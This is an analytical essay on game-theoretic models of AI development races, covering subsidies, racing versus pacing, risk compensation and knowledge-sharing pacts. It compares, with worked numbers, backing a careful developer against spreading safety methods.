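In the original model with public capabilities, the second team knows it will lose and gives up. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, studied a race in which the trailing side still has a chance. Two countries gain knowledge over time, partly by luck, so the one behind may catch up. In each period, a country can wait and learn more, or it can use either a powerful version of the technology that it understands poorly or a weaker one it understands better. The powerful version gives a country a better chance of winning, but it also carries a higher risk of a disaster that would hurt the two of them.

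Whether the laggard gambles depends on its enmity and on how far behind it is. If it doesn't much mind losing, or is so far behind that a gamble would hardly help, it waits, and the race becomes more dangerous if the laggard catches up. If it hates losing and is fairly close, it uses the risky version and may push the leader into taking more risk too. In that case, the world is safer if the laggard catches up.

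The paper compares the competitors to runners near the finish. Runners who are level may not dare to cheat, because they could win honestly and might be caught. Those far behind have given up. The dangerous runner is a little way back and can win only by cheating. If the United States were the first to start developing a dangerous weapon, the United Kingdom probably would not rush to develop one too, but Russia might.

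A modest lead could therefore be worse than none. If a funder or government moves a careful team slightly ahead of a bitter rival, the rival may decide it has to gamble. A larger lead could make the rival give up, and better relations could make it willing to lose. The model doesn't define a close race in months, so we can't use it to judge whether China's average lag of seven months is small enough to be dangerous.

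### When subsidising one developer helps

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, asked directly what happens when somebody gives one developer cheaper computing power. (Emery-Xu is the Emery of the earlier paper.) Each developer in their model buys computing and divides it between performance and safety. If it spends X_p on performance and X_s on safety, it gets:

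- performance p = B × X_p^β
- safety s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

Here s is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so s = 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one. A and B measure how productive the developer is, α and β measure how much extra computing helps, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance, so one with three times the performance of its only rival has a 75% chance.

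Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 2. A developer that doubles its spending on both performance and safety multiplies its odds of avoiding disaster by 2^(0.5 − 1), or about 0.71. Odds of ten to one fall to about seven to one. In general, if identical developers all get cheaper computing, they become less safe when θ is greater than α/β and safer when θ is smaller. A government that subsidises the whole industry could therefore make an accident more likely even though every company spends more on safety.

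If one developer is subsidised so heavily that the price it pays approaches zero, the chance of avoiding disaster approaches 100%. The other developers can hardly compete, so the favoured one can stop worrying about performance and spend heavily on safety. But a moderate subsidy can make disaster more likely, because it increases the developer's performance without removing the competition.

The paper also compares possible recipients of the subsidy. In its main examples, one developer is twice as good as the other at turning computing into performance, and the subsidy halves the price of computing. Subsidising the more productive developer is best if higher performance makes safety moderately harder to achieve, but subsidising neither is best if it makes safety much harder.

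The paper finds a clear result in favour of backing a careful team only in special conditions, and the result depends on what "careful" means. A developer might be careful because it believes that safety is hard to achieve. In that case, it is better to subsidise the careful developer if its rival is extremely overconfident and only the winner can cause a disaster. If the rival is only somewhat overconfident, or any developer can cause a disaster, subsidising the careful developer is not reliably better.

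A developer might also be careful because it expects to lose more from a disaster. In many of the cases modelled, it was then better to subsidise its less careful rival. When the careful developer pulls ahead, the rival cuts a lot of safety to keep up. If the rival pulls ahead instead, it spends more on safety because it is under less pressure, and the careful developer cuts little of its own. This is a serious problem for the one-team strategy because it arises even when supporters have judged the team's character correctly.

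These findings assume that every developer wants the prize and values safety only because a disaster would take it away. Jensen and his co-authors note that a developer who cared purely about safety would behave differently. Supporters of a careful company therefore have to believe that it doesn't respond to the prize as its rivals do, and Anthropic's decision to relax its pause policy when competitors kept going makes this harder to believe. The researchers checked their claims by solving the model for many sets of numbers, which is weaker than a proof. The model also doesn't let developers enter or leave the race, although driving rivals out would be a major effect of a huge subsidy.

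A philanthropic funder could offer a moderate subsidy at best. A government might be able to shut the other leading companies out of the race by restricting their access to chips or data centres.

### How strong the incentive to race might be

Most of these papers find the direction of an effect but don't estimate its size for AI companies. Gan (2026) quantifies it in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each choose how much of their computing to use for making models more capable. They use 5% for safety and the rest to serve customers.

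Gan took the main scenario from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. If each company spends half its computing on capabilities, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. If a common rule set the share that was best for the three companies together, the period would last 69 months and the risk would be about 6%. The rule would cut capability research to 0.06% of computing, which is close to a pause. If the rule could delay the finish by no more than 12 months, the risk would fall only to 47%.

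The companies race because each gets the whole benefit of its own speed but bears only part of the danger. Gan measures this incentive by how much a month of delay must lower cumulative hazard, a running total of the monthly danger, before a company will accept it. The three companies acting together would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.0025. A company in the race requires 0.083, which is 33 times as much. About nine-tenths of that figure comes from the prize for commercial leadership, and the rest comes from impatience and from ignoring the danger to the other companies.

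That ratio comes from Gan's assumptions, not from measurements of real companies. Gan assumed that companies would spend half their computing on capabilities, then chose the strength of the prize that would make them do so. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the ratio falls from 33 to about seven. The common rule would then reduce the risk from 25% to about 4%.

The risk rises with the number of companies, from 53% with two to 75% with three and 81% with four or five. By Gan's formula, a single company would choose the same slow pace as the common rule, because it would have no one to beat and would bear all the danger itself. This is about the best result supporters of a merger could hope for, but the model includes no foreign rival and no government urging the company to hurry.

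In these comparisons, Gan gives each new company its own computing power. In *The AGI race and existential risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn instead divide a fixed amount of resources among more companies. According to Gan's summary, the industry then shifts resources towards speed. Both results favour having fewer competitors.

### What one team's restraint achieves

In Gan's model, if only one of the three companies slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two reduce their capability research from 50% of computing to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That drop is 27% of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three. Restraint by one company therefore helps considerably in the model, though the company would lose money by it. Gan says an unenforced promise by all three wouldn't last, because each would gain by speeding up again. He also cites Fudenberg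 and Koh (2026), who find that hidden capabilities make it harder to sustain a slower pace.

In Armstrong's model, whether the leading team lowers the risk by refusing to race depends on the teams behind it. Suppose there are two teams, the capability gap is 0.2 and enmity is 1. If both race, the risk is 80%. If the leader refuses to go below complete safety, its rival wins, but has to reduce its own safety only to just under 0.8, so the risk is about 20%. If there is also a third team 0.1 behind the second, those two race each other when the leader holds back, and the second team wins with a safety level of only 0.1. The risk is then 90%, which is worse than if the leader had raced.

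Anthropic argues that if a responsible developer stopped, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This argument fits the second case better than the first. The second case also looks more like the real industry, because several companies are close to the front. But a company that uses this argument should be able to say which competitors would race each other if it stopped, and how close they are.

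In Gan's model, the race would also slow if every company published all its capability findings at once, because none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Level teams race recklessly in Armstrong's model because either can still win by cutting safety, whereas in Gan's case they stay level whatever they do. Real companies would publish late or hold something back, and foreign rivals would read the findings too, so the result is mainly a warning that a small remaining advantage can restart a race.

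### An experiment with players who fell behind

All these models assume that people work out their interests correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people recruited online to play a race for money, with each person acting as a company developing a technology. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs.

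In each round, each player chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe one moved them 1.5 steps. If both chose safe, each earned one unit, worth two pence. If both chose unsafe, each earned two units. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the safe one 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further at the end won 100 units, or each got 50 if they tied.

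A winner who had made unsafe choices could suffer a setback at the end and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of the winner's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In a nine-round game with a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always chose the safe option would each earn 59 units, while two who always chose the unsafe option could each expect about seven.

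Players still chose the unsafe option 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that players would be safer at 90% than at 60%, and that players' general attitude to risk would help explain their choices. The data supported neither prediction.

They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players copied each other. In the fullest analysis, if a player had chosen safe in the previous round and the two players were about level, that player's odds of choosing unsafe next were about 80% higher when the opponent had just chosen unsafe.

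The finding in the paper's title is much weaker. When both players had just chosen safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out each player's first choice. Among players who had just chosen unsafe against a safe opponent, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. A simpler analysis that didn't separate these situations found, if anything, slightly more unsafe play among players who were ahead.

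The rules may have given losing players another reason to be unsafe, because only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback. A player who had given up on the prize could choose unsafe in every remaining round and earn more at no risk. But in an AI race, a losing developer could be caught in the same disaster as everyone else. The experiment is useful evidence that unsafe behaviour can spread between competitors, but only weak evidence that laggards gamble.

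### What the models leave out

None of these models includes the process of merging. They can compare a race among five teams with a race among two, but they leave out negotiations, the loss of key staff to competitors, and the possibility that a merger frightens a foreign government into starting its own project. Forethought's doubts about a single Western project are mostly about factors like these, so the models can't resolve them.

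Most of the models also leave out the law, but a simple one is easy to add to Armstrong's. Suppose a regulator forbids any team to go below a safety level of 0.5, enmity is 1 and the leader is 0.2 ahead. The second team can no longer undercut the leader by dropping its safety to zero, so the leader can choose almost 0.7, which is the legal minimum plus its lead. The risk then falls from 80% to about 30%. But if the second team is in a country that doesn't enforce the rule, the leader's safety level goes back to 0.2.

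Gan's model gives a less encouraging result for a spending rule. If every company has to spend 25% of its computing on safety, the companies also spend more on capabilities, using computing that would otherwise serve customers. The risk falls from 75% to 54%, a worthwhile reduction that still leaves it very high. The White House accord of September 2026 doesn't limit speed, so in Gan's model each company still gains as much as before from hurrying.

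The most important thing these models leave out may be that teams can misjudge their own safety. In Armstrong's model, a team that chooses safety of 0.9 gets exactly that. A real team has to estimate how safe it is, and racing favours teams that overestimate. If two equally capable companies both intend to be completely safe, but one believes it needs three months of tests and the other believes it needs six, the first will finish sooner, even if six months was right. With more companies, the winner is likely to be even more overconfident, much as the person who publishes a dangerous result is likely to be the most optimistic about it. Jensen and his co-authors include one form of this error by letting developers misjudge how hard safety is, but each developer in their model knows exactly what the others believe.

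A longer lead would have given Anthropic more time to notice that its security tests were misconfigured, but the extra time would have helped only if Anthropic had thought to check them.

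## What sharing safety knowledge does to a race

In Armstrong's race model, a team that adds 0.1 to its safety always loses 0.1 from its score. People who spread safety theory hope to reduce that loss, so that every team can be more careful without falling behind. Whether this makes the race safer depends on how much of its lead the front-runner loses and on what developers do with the effort they save.

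### Cheaper safety and a shorter lead

Armstrong and colleagues fixed the amount of speed a team loses for each unit of safety. This reference extends their model by letting that amount vary. If each unit of safety reduces speed by k units, a team's score is c − ks, and the original model is the case where k is 1. If everyone knows everyone's capability and the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only if its safety level is below s − Δ/k, rather than s − Δ. The rest of the reasoning is unchanged, so the leader sets s to Δ/(ke) or 1, whichever is smaller.

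Suppose the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 1. When the safety penalty k is 1, the leader chooses safety of 0.3. If new safety theory halves k to 0.5, the leader chooses 0.6, and the risk of disaster falls from 70% to 40%. But if the same knowledge also halves the lead to 0.15, safety drops back to 0.3 and the risk returns to 70%. Sharing helps in this model only if it cuts k by a larger factor than it cuts the lead.

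This condition is hard to meet when leads are short. A typical stay at the top of Epoch AI's index lasts about seven weeks. If a shared method reduces the work needed for safety by a fifth, sharing it does net harm if it shortens the lead by more than a fifth, or about ten days. A method like RLHF, which also improved the product, could easily save a rival ten days, while a warning about a faulty test would save it almost no time.

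Sharing may also make rivals less hostile, which would offset part of the effect of losing a lead. In the example where both k and Δ halve, safety is 0.4 instead of 0.3 if enmity falls from 1 to 0.75.

If nothing leaks, the average benefit is large. Halving k has the same effect as doubling µ, the importance of capability compared with cutting corners. When enmity and µ are both 1, halving k cuts the average risk from 67% to 42% with two teams and from 83% to 67% with five. Armstrong and his co-authors thought people could do little about µ except steer research towards approaches where taking risks gains a team little. Making safety easier would be another way to get the same result.

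The effect of sharing also depends on who already has the method. Suppose the leader invents it. With enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety rises to 0.6 whether it keeps the method secret or shares it with its rival. The rival's last resort is to drop its own safety to zero, and a method that makes safety slow a team down less doesn't help a team with no safety. With less enmity, sharing can do harm. If enmity is 0.5 and the lead is 0.1, a leader that alone has the method can be completely safe, but if its rival has it too, the leader can manage only 0.4, because the rival can now overtake while staying fairly safe and so has more reason to try.

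A leader that already has the best safety theory therefore gains nothing in this model by giving it away. The argument for spreading safety theory is that, as Turchin and his co-authors assume, the inventor usually isn't the leader, or that a losing team's system could also cause a disaster. An academic group that gives the leader its method doubles the leader's safety in the first example, even if nobody else reads the paper.

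### Spending safety on speed

Sharing safety knowledge can fail to reduce risk even when nothing leaks. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) opens with a scenario in which researchers discover a cheap way to align many AI systems and explain it to every relevant company and government. A few years later, the systems that companies deploy are just as risky as before.

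One explanation is risk compensation, which means taking more risk because a safety measure has made each step less dangerous. In a 1975 paper on car safety rules, which the decision-making website Farnam Street gives as an early example, the economist Sam Peltzman argued that people in safer cars drove more recklessly and so moved some of the danger onto pedestrians. Later researchers have mostly found smaller effects. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, by Modeling Cooperation, which built the app with Trager, notes that compensation usually cancels only part of the benefit of seat belts and bicycle helmets. But compensation is worse among AI companies because they compete, they are weakly regulated, and most of the people they endanger have no say in their decisions.

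In the model, each developer chooses a point on a curve of safety against performance. A breakthrough moves the curve, so a developer can have more safety at the same performance, more performance at the same safety, or some of each.

In a simpler example, competition can cancel the whole gain. Two equal developers compete, and each developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. Only the winner can cause a disaster, and neither developer gets anything from losing or from a disaster. Raising performance by 1% lowers the odds of avoiding a disaster by about 2%.

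The odds of avoiding a disaster start at three to one, so the risk is 25%. If one developer raises its performance by 1%, its chance of winning rises by about 0.5%, from 50% to 50.25%. Its chance of a safe result also falls by about 0.5%, which is 2% multiplied by the 25% risk. The gain and loss cancel out, so the developer keeps its performance unchanged.

Now a shared breakthrough doubles the odds of safety to six to one, and the risk falls to 14%. An extra 1% of performance still raises the chance of winning by 0.5%, but lowers the chance of safety by only about 0.3%. Both developers therefore improve performance until the risk is 25% again, when their systems perform 41% better. Neither has gained on the other, and a second breakthrough would have the same result.

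This changes if the developers can't go much faster. If they can raise performance by only 10%, perhaps because they have run out of chips, the risk settles at about 17%. Modeling Cooperation calls such a limit the performance boundary, the point beyond which more performance is prohibitively expensive. The effect of a safety improvement on total risk depends mainly on how close developers are to it:

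- Risk falls if developers are already at the boundary, because they have nothing to spend the extra safety on.
- Risk may stay the same if they are far from the boundary. A small improvement can then disappear completely, and only a very large one is sure to help, because it takes developers all the way to the boundary with some safety left over.
- Risk can rise in rare cases. The improvement has to work at every level of performance, and the rule for deciding the winner has to take a particular mathematical form. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice.

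Safety research may therefore help most when companies don't care about safety. Such companies already push performance as far as they can, while careful ones have held some back and may release it once safety improves. But companies that don't care are also the least likely to adopt a new safety method, unless they give up nothing by doing so or the law requires it. The limit on performance may also rise, since a safety method sometimes leads to a better design. Modeling Cooperation's model leaves this out, though the group expects that developers at the limit would then compensate less than developers far from it.

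The example also suggests that strict liability for accidents might lower the risk when sharing another safety method would not. If each developer would lose as much from a disaster as it would gain from winning, they settle at a risk of 12.5% instead of 25%, however easy safety is to achieve. With five equal developers and no liability, they settle at 40%.

Nobody has measured how strongly AI companies compensate, and it would be hard to see from outside. A company might respond to better monitoring by letting its agents work unsupervised for longer, and an outsider would notice only that the agents had become more useful.

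### When firms race and when they pace

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Later that month, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), examined when profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them. The paper models two firms that can each choose any speed from zero (a pause) to one (full speed) and change it at any time.

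A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or society's preparedness, rises at a fixed speed, g, that is slower than full speed. Nobody is in danger as long as the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Once it goes above, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and that risk may grow the further the firm is above the threshold. Pausing doesn't remove the danger until the threshold catches up with existing systems.

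A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability increases and shrink at a smaller rate, β, as its rival's capability increases. Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, pairs of plans that neither firm would want to change alone. In the racing equilibrium, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing equilibrium, two firms that are level at the threshold advance only as fast as safety does. If one is ahead, the other races to catch up, and the leader may wait for it.

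The result depends on the hazard, roughly the risk of disaster per year while racing:

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and no pacing equilibrium exists.
- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing isn't.

For example, suppose that a year at full speed adds about 20% to a firm's profits and takes about 10% from its rival's, and that safety advances at half of full speed. If both firms slow down to that speed, each gives up about 5% of profit growth a year. A firm that slows down alone gives up 10%, because its rival keeps taking customers from it. Slowing down to avoid a hazard of 7% a year is therefore worthwhile if both firms do it, but not if only one does.

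In that middle range, each firm does what it expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a leader faces a rival that will race whatever happens. The leader's payoff is 0.3396 if it paces until the rival catches up and 0.3448 if it races immediately, so it gives up a safe period for a gain of less than 2%. If the rival would pace after catching up, the leader would do better to wait for it.

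Two firms can enforce pacing if each threatens to race forever once the other stops pacing. The threat works only if both would rather pace together than race together, so it can't sustain pacing when the hazard is low.

### Why faster safety research may not end the race

In this model, faster safety progress either favours pacing or leaves it unaffected. A firm that keeps to the threshold can advance almost as fast as one that races, so it gives up less. But faster safety progress also makes racing less dangerous, because racers get ahead of safety more slowly. If the hazard depends on how far ahead of safety they are, this can allow the racing equilibrium to persist.

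The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formulas to the same two firms, assuming they discount future profits at 30% a year. In the middle column, the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. In the last column, the hazard starts at zero at the threshold and rises by a fixed number of percentage points for each year's worth of full-speed development above it.

| Speed of safety progress | Constant hazard: pacing possible from, racing possible up to | Growing hazard: pacing possible from, racing possible up to |
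|---|---|---|
| Half of full speed | 5% and 10% a year | 2.9 and 7.5 points |
| Nine-tenths of full speed | 1% and 2% a year | 2.2 and 4.8 points |
| Almost full speed | Nearly zero | 2 and 4 points |

With a constant hazard of 4% a year, the two firms are certain to race if safety research moves at half the speed of the fastest firm, but raising that to nine-tenths means a race can't last. With a growing hazard of 3 points, both racing and pacing are possible at every speed in the table. So even if safety researchers nearly kept up with the fastest firm, the two firms might still race because each expected the other to.

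The effect also depends on the kind of safety knowledge people share. Some knowledge raises the threshold, so that firms can safely build more capable systems. Other knowledge makes it less dangerous to be above the threshold, such as a better way to contain an AI that misbehaves. Suppose the firms in the example are pacing, with safety at half speed and a constant hazard of 6% a year for anyone who races. They face no risk. A shared containment method then cuts the hazard to 4%. This is below the 5% at which pacing becomes possible, so the firms start to race, and the risk rises from zero to 4% a year even though the method works as promised.

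A breakthrough that raises the threshold suddenly is safer to share. If the firms are pacing, they speed up until they reach the new threshold and then slow down again. They use the whole gain to advance capability, as in risk compensation, but the risk stays at zero. If they are racing, the breakthrough delays the danger. One worth half a year of full-speed development delays it by a year when safety advances at half speed. Firms far above the threshold keep racing, but firms closer to it may find it worth pausing until safety catches up, so a large enough breakthrough could change the outcome by bringing firms back within that range.

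The model has important limits. It includes only two firms and assumes that safety improves on its own, so neither firm has to pay for the research or decide whether to share it. It also assumes that both firms know the hazard. A firm that believed the hazard was only 3% a year would race even if its rival was pacing, so sharing convincing evidence of danger might be more useful than sharing a method. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the firms care only about their profits, and note that pacing would be easier if firms cared about the harm to others.

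### Hidden progress

Companies know much more about their own unreleased models than about their rivals'. Fudenberg and Koh model this by assuming that a new capability becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only when the firm deploys it, after a fixed delay. A firm can then break a pacing arrangement and race in secret until it releases the first model it developed at the faster pace. If the delay is six months and safety advances at half speed, the firm gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before its rival can respond. The rival can then race too but may never catch up.

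In the middle range of hazards, pacing therefore survives only if the delay is short enough. In the example with a constant hazard and safety at half speed, pacing survives delays of up to about five months at a hazard of 5.5% a year and ten and a half months at 6%. Above the upper cutoff of 10%, pacing survives any delay, because a firm prefers being safe to racing, whatever its rival does.

Information helps Fudenberg and Koh's firms cooperate because they keep watching one another and can punish a cheat. This differs from Armstrong's finding that teams can be more dangerous when they know one another's capabilities, because each of Armstrong's teams chooses its safety once and can't react to the others. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators stationed inside a company, such as staff of the testing organisation METR, could shorten the delay. A company could let evaluators report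 how capable its unreleased models are without revealing how it trained them. Rivals would then know when to worry, but the report wouldn't help them catch up.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader could also offer to share its knowledge with a rival if the rival stays out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary working paper, is named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power and checks that they aren't building bombs.

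In the model, two countries accumulate ordinary AI discoveries, one of which will eventually produce transformative AI and end the race. Nobody knows in advance which one. Research can also cause accidents that harm both countries. Under the pact, the laggard stops its own research. Whenever the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both return to racing.

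The leader is then sure to finish first, and the laggard keeps receiving useful technology without paying for the research. Accidents become rarer because only one country is experimenting, and it shares only what it has already tested.

Paying the laggard in money sometimes works, but the gap then grows with each discovery the leader makes. Once the laggard is too far behind to be a threat, the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it may refuse the deal at the start. Sharing technology instead keeps the laggard a credible competitor, which gives the leader a reason to keep its promise.

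According to *The IAEA Solution*, when the rewards of being ahead are high, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between rivals is "neither too large nor too small". In one worked example, a laggard one discovery behind would rather race because it has a good chance of winning, and a leader three or more ahead would rather race than share. Both accept the pact only when the gap is exactly two discoveries.

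For this middle range to exist, discoveries must also come often, each must be unlikely to be the decisive one, and ordinary discoveries must be moderately valuable. A distant laggard gives up anyway if they are worth little, and sharing doesn't work at any gap if they are worth a great deal. The stakes of the final breakthrough must also be high. When Stafford and Trager made losing a quarter as bad, the leader had less to fear from a race and refused to share at any gap.

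The pact can survive some opportunities to cheat. If the laggard can do research in secret, it may still decide not to when the breakthrough is far off or accidents are likely and damaging. If the leader can hide its discoveries, the two can agree on regular handovers instead. But a leader that has had bad luck may have nothing new to hand over, and the deal then collapses because the laggard can't tell bad luck from cheating.

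### The comparison with the nuclear bargain

Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the United Nations General Assembly approved in 1968. In 1963 President Kennedy had warned of a vast increase in the number of nuclear powers within a decade. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, although about forty have had the ability to build them.

The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted a treaty that only banned the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without them objected that they would get nothing in return for permanent inferiority, and some could have built a bomb within a decade. The superpowers revised the draft, and Article IV of the treaty promises "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful uses. Stafford and Trager see this as a case of their middle range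 of gaps, because the countries that objected were close enough to be a threat but far enough behind to accept help instead of building a bomb.

The historical record only partly fits the model. The historian Dane Swango denies that the United States meant the treaty as such an exchange. The United States also shared nuclear technology with countries that stayed outside the treaty. Several studies that Stafford and Trager cite found that countries that received civil nuclear help were more likely to seek the bomb, though one also found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely. India's first nuclear explosion, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Most suppliers then began to help only countries that had joined a non-proliferation agreement, and some countries joined for that reason. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985,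 announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

For AI, the hardest question is what knowledge the leader would share. A laggard will leave the race only in exchange for something it wants, and safety theory that just adds to its costs gives it little reason to leave. The leader would have to share knowledge that improves the laggard's products, which is the dual-use knowledge that people worried about leaks would keep secret. A laggard that later broke the pact would return to the race no further behind than before and with better technology.

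The pact would also be difficult to arrange between companies. American courts might see it as an agreement to restrict output, and a deal between two companies would leave several others racing. The pact suits governments better, but China would have to accept second place permanently. Many of the countries that gave up nuclear weapons had an ally that promised to defend them with its own, and the United States has made China no such promise.

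## Comparing the strategies with numbers, and combining them

Backing one team changes who is likely to build AGI first, while spreading safety theory changes how dangerous the AGI will be if somebody else builds it. The calculation below compares the two effects using invented inputs, because nobody knows the right numbers.

### One calculation for both strategies

Suppose for now that only the first AGI matters, and that a careful team has a 10% chance of building it. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if that team is first and 50% if anyone else is. The total risk is then 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 46%, and almost all of it comes from the other developers.

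A funder can afford only one of two projects. Backing the team until it has a 30% chance of finishing first lowers the total risk to 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 38%. Spreading safety theory that cuts the others' risk from 50% to 40% lowers the total to 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4, or 37%.

Sharing the theory reduces total risk by one percentage point more than backing the team, but sharing a slightly less useful theory would reduce it by less than backing the team. If q is the team's chance of finishing first, c is its risk and r is everyone else's, the total risk is qc + (1 − q)r. Backing the team raises q by Δq, which removes Δq(r − c) of risk, and sharing the theory cuts r by x, which removes (1 − q)x. The two strategies are equally good when x = Δq(r − c)/(1 − q), which here is 0.2 × 0.4/0.9, so a theory has to cut the other developers' risk by about nine percentage points to match backing the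 team.

### Changing one assumption at a time

| What changes | Total risk with neither | With backing | With sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 38% | 37% |
| Backing raises the team's chance only to 12% | 46% | 45.2% | 37% |
| The backed team is no safer than the rest | 50% | 50% | 41% |
| Backing makes rivals hurry, which raises their risk to 55% | 46% | 41.5% | 37% |
| Sharing helps laggards catch up, which halves the team's chance to 5% | 46% | 38% | 38.5% |
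| The other developers spend half of the extra safety on speed | 46% | 38% | 41.5% |

Helping teams that are behind catch up does little harm here, because the careful team was unlikely to win anyway. Even if it lost its whole chance, the total risk would be only 40%. A careful team in the lead has much more to lose from sharing. If it starts with a 40% chance of finishing first, the total risk is 34%, and the risk stays at exactly 34% if sharing halves that chance.

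Backing a team reduces risk only if that team is safer than the developers it might beat. If there is a 50% chance that supporters have misjudged the team's safety, backing it removes four points of risk on average instead of eight, while sharing the theory widely still removes nine.

Dropping the assumption that only the first AGI matters changes the results most. Suppose the careful team is certain to finish first, but its AGI does not stop three later projects. The chance that the world survives all four is 0.9 × 0.5³, or 11%, without sharing the theory and 0.9 × 0.6³, or 19%, with sharing. The order of the projects doesn't affect the product, so the chance would be the same if the careful team finished last. Money spent on making the team first is then wasted, unless it also prevents a careless project. Sharing helps, but 19% is still terrible. For the world to have an even chance of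 surviving, the theory would have to cut the risk from each later project to about 18%.

The answer depends most on whether a safe first AGI stops or contains later ones. If it does, the next most important inputs are how far support can raise the team's chance of being first and how much of the safety gained from sharing theory remains after developers give up some of it for speed. The careful team's exact level of risk matters much less, since halving it from 10% to 5% adds only one point to the benefit of backing the team.

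These inputs also differ between supporters. A philanthropist who can raise the team's chance only from 10% to 12% would lower the total risk no more than a theory that cuts the others' risk by one point. A government that could raise the team's chance to 60% would lower the total risk to 26%, and a theory would have to cut the others' risk by 22 points to match that.

Doing both projects lowers the total risk by 15 points, to 31%. This is slightly less than the sum of the two separate reductions, because making a developer safer lowers the total risk less when that developer is less likely to win. If the funder instead splits one budget evenly, and half the money buys half of each effect, the risk is 38%, so splitting is no better than funding only one project. Combining the strategies makes the most sense when the same work serves both, as when a leading company's safety research makes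 its own AGI safer and the company then gives the results away.

### A leader that publishes only its safety methods

In the simplest combination, a leading company publishes its safety methods and keeps its capability methods secret. It can start without anyone's consent, unlike a leader that trades knowledge for a rival's restraint. Its rivals only have to read the papers and use the methods. With the invented numbers, a careful team with a 30% chance of finishing first lowers the risk to 31% if rivals use the methods, and leaves it at 38% if they don't. If the papers also help rivals catch up and the team's chance drops to 20%, the risk is 34%, still lower than with either strategy alone.

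The company has to decide which methods are which, and this is difficult even when it is only reporting on safety. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic says it can't publish all its safety information because some could help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing and training. Anthropic therefore shows outside evaluators far more than it shows the public and lets them publish their conclusions.

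But even the evaluators with the most access may not see the architecture of its models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, cites a person familiar with such arrangements as saying that a company's most valuable secrets can also be relevant to a model's risks. For example, a design that let a model reason without writing its thoughts in words would interest both a competitor and anyone trying to catch the model lying. The company first decides what to withhold, so it will probably withhold some of the knowledge that other developers most need for safety.

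### Selling safety as a service

A team could also sell its safety methods, as Turchin and colleagues suggest, and use the income to stay competitive. Selling the methods would let the team turn away dangerous customers, which it couldn't do if it published them.

A service would reach fewer developers than a free paper but might help each of them more. In the first calculation, a paper that cuts every other developer's risk from 50% to 40% gives a total risk of 37%. A service that cuts the risk to 30%, but that only half of those developers buy, gives the same total. The developers that refuse to buy are probably the ones in the greatest hurry rather than a random half, and the service would not reduce their risk.

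The seller also needs customers to let it work on their unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic would be unlikely to let each other's engineers do this, so an independent company would find it easier to sell the service than a competitor would. CNA reports that Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, is arranging to provide a similar service by testing Anthropic's models, which includes attacking them and checking whether they behave as intended. Testing finds faults but doesn't necessarily fix them, so this is only part of what Turchin and his co-authors had in mind.

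### Anthropic's race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) gives a more ambitious account of how a leading company can make its rivals safer. He describes the theory behind Anthropic as a "Race to the Top". In this theory, other companies can adopt the safety methods that Anthropic publishes. Its responsible practices attract talented staff, so rivals have to match those practices. Its public analyses of risk help society supervise the whole industry. Amodei says this doesn't mean "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI".

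Much of the pressure comes from recruitment. Amodei asks candidates who join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says once a few people have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He doesn't name the practices or the companies, so outsiders can check little of this. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the other companies about why the candidates turned them down.

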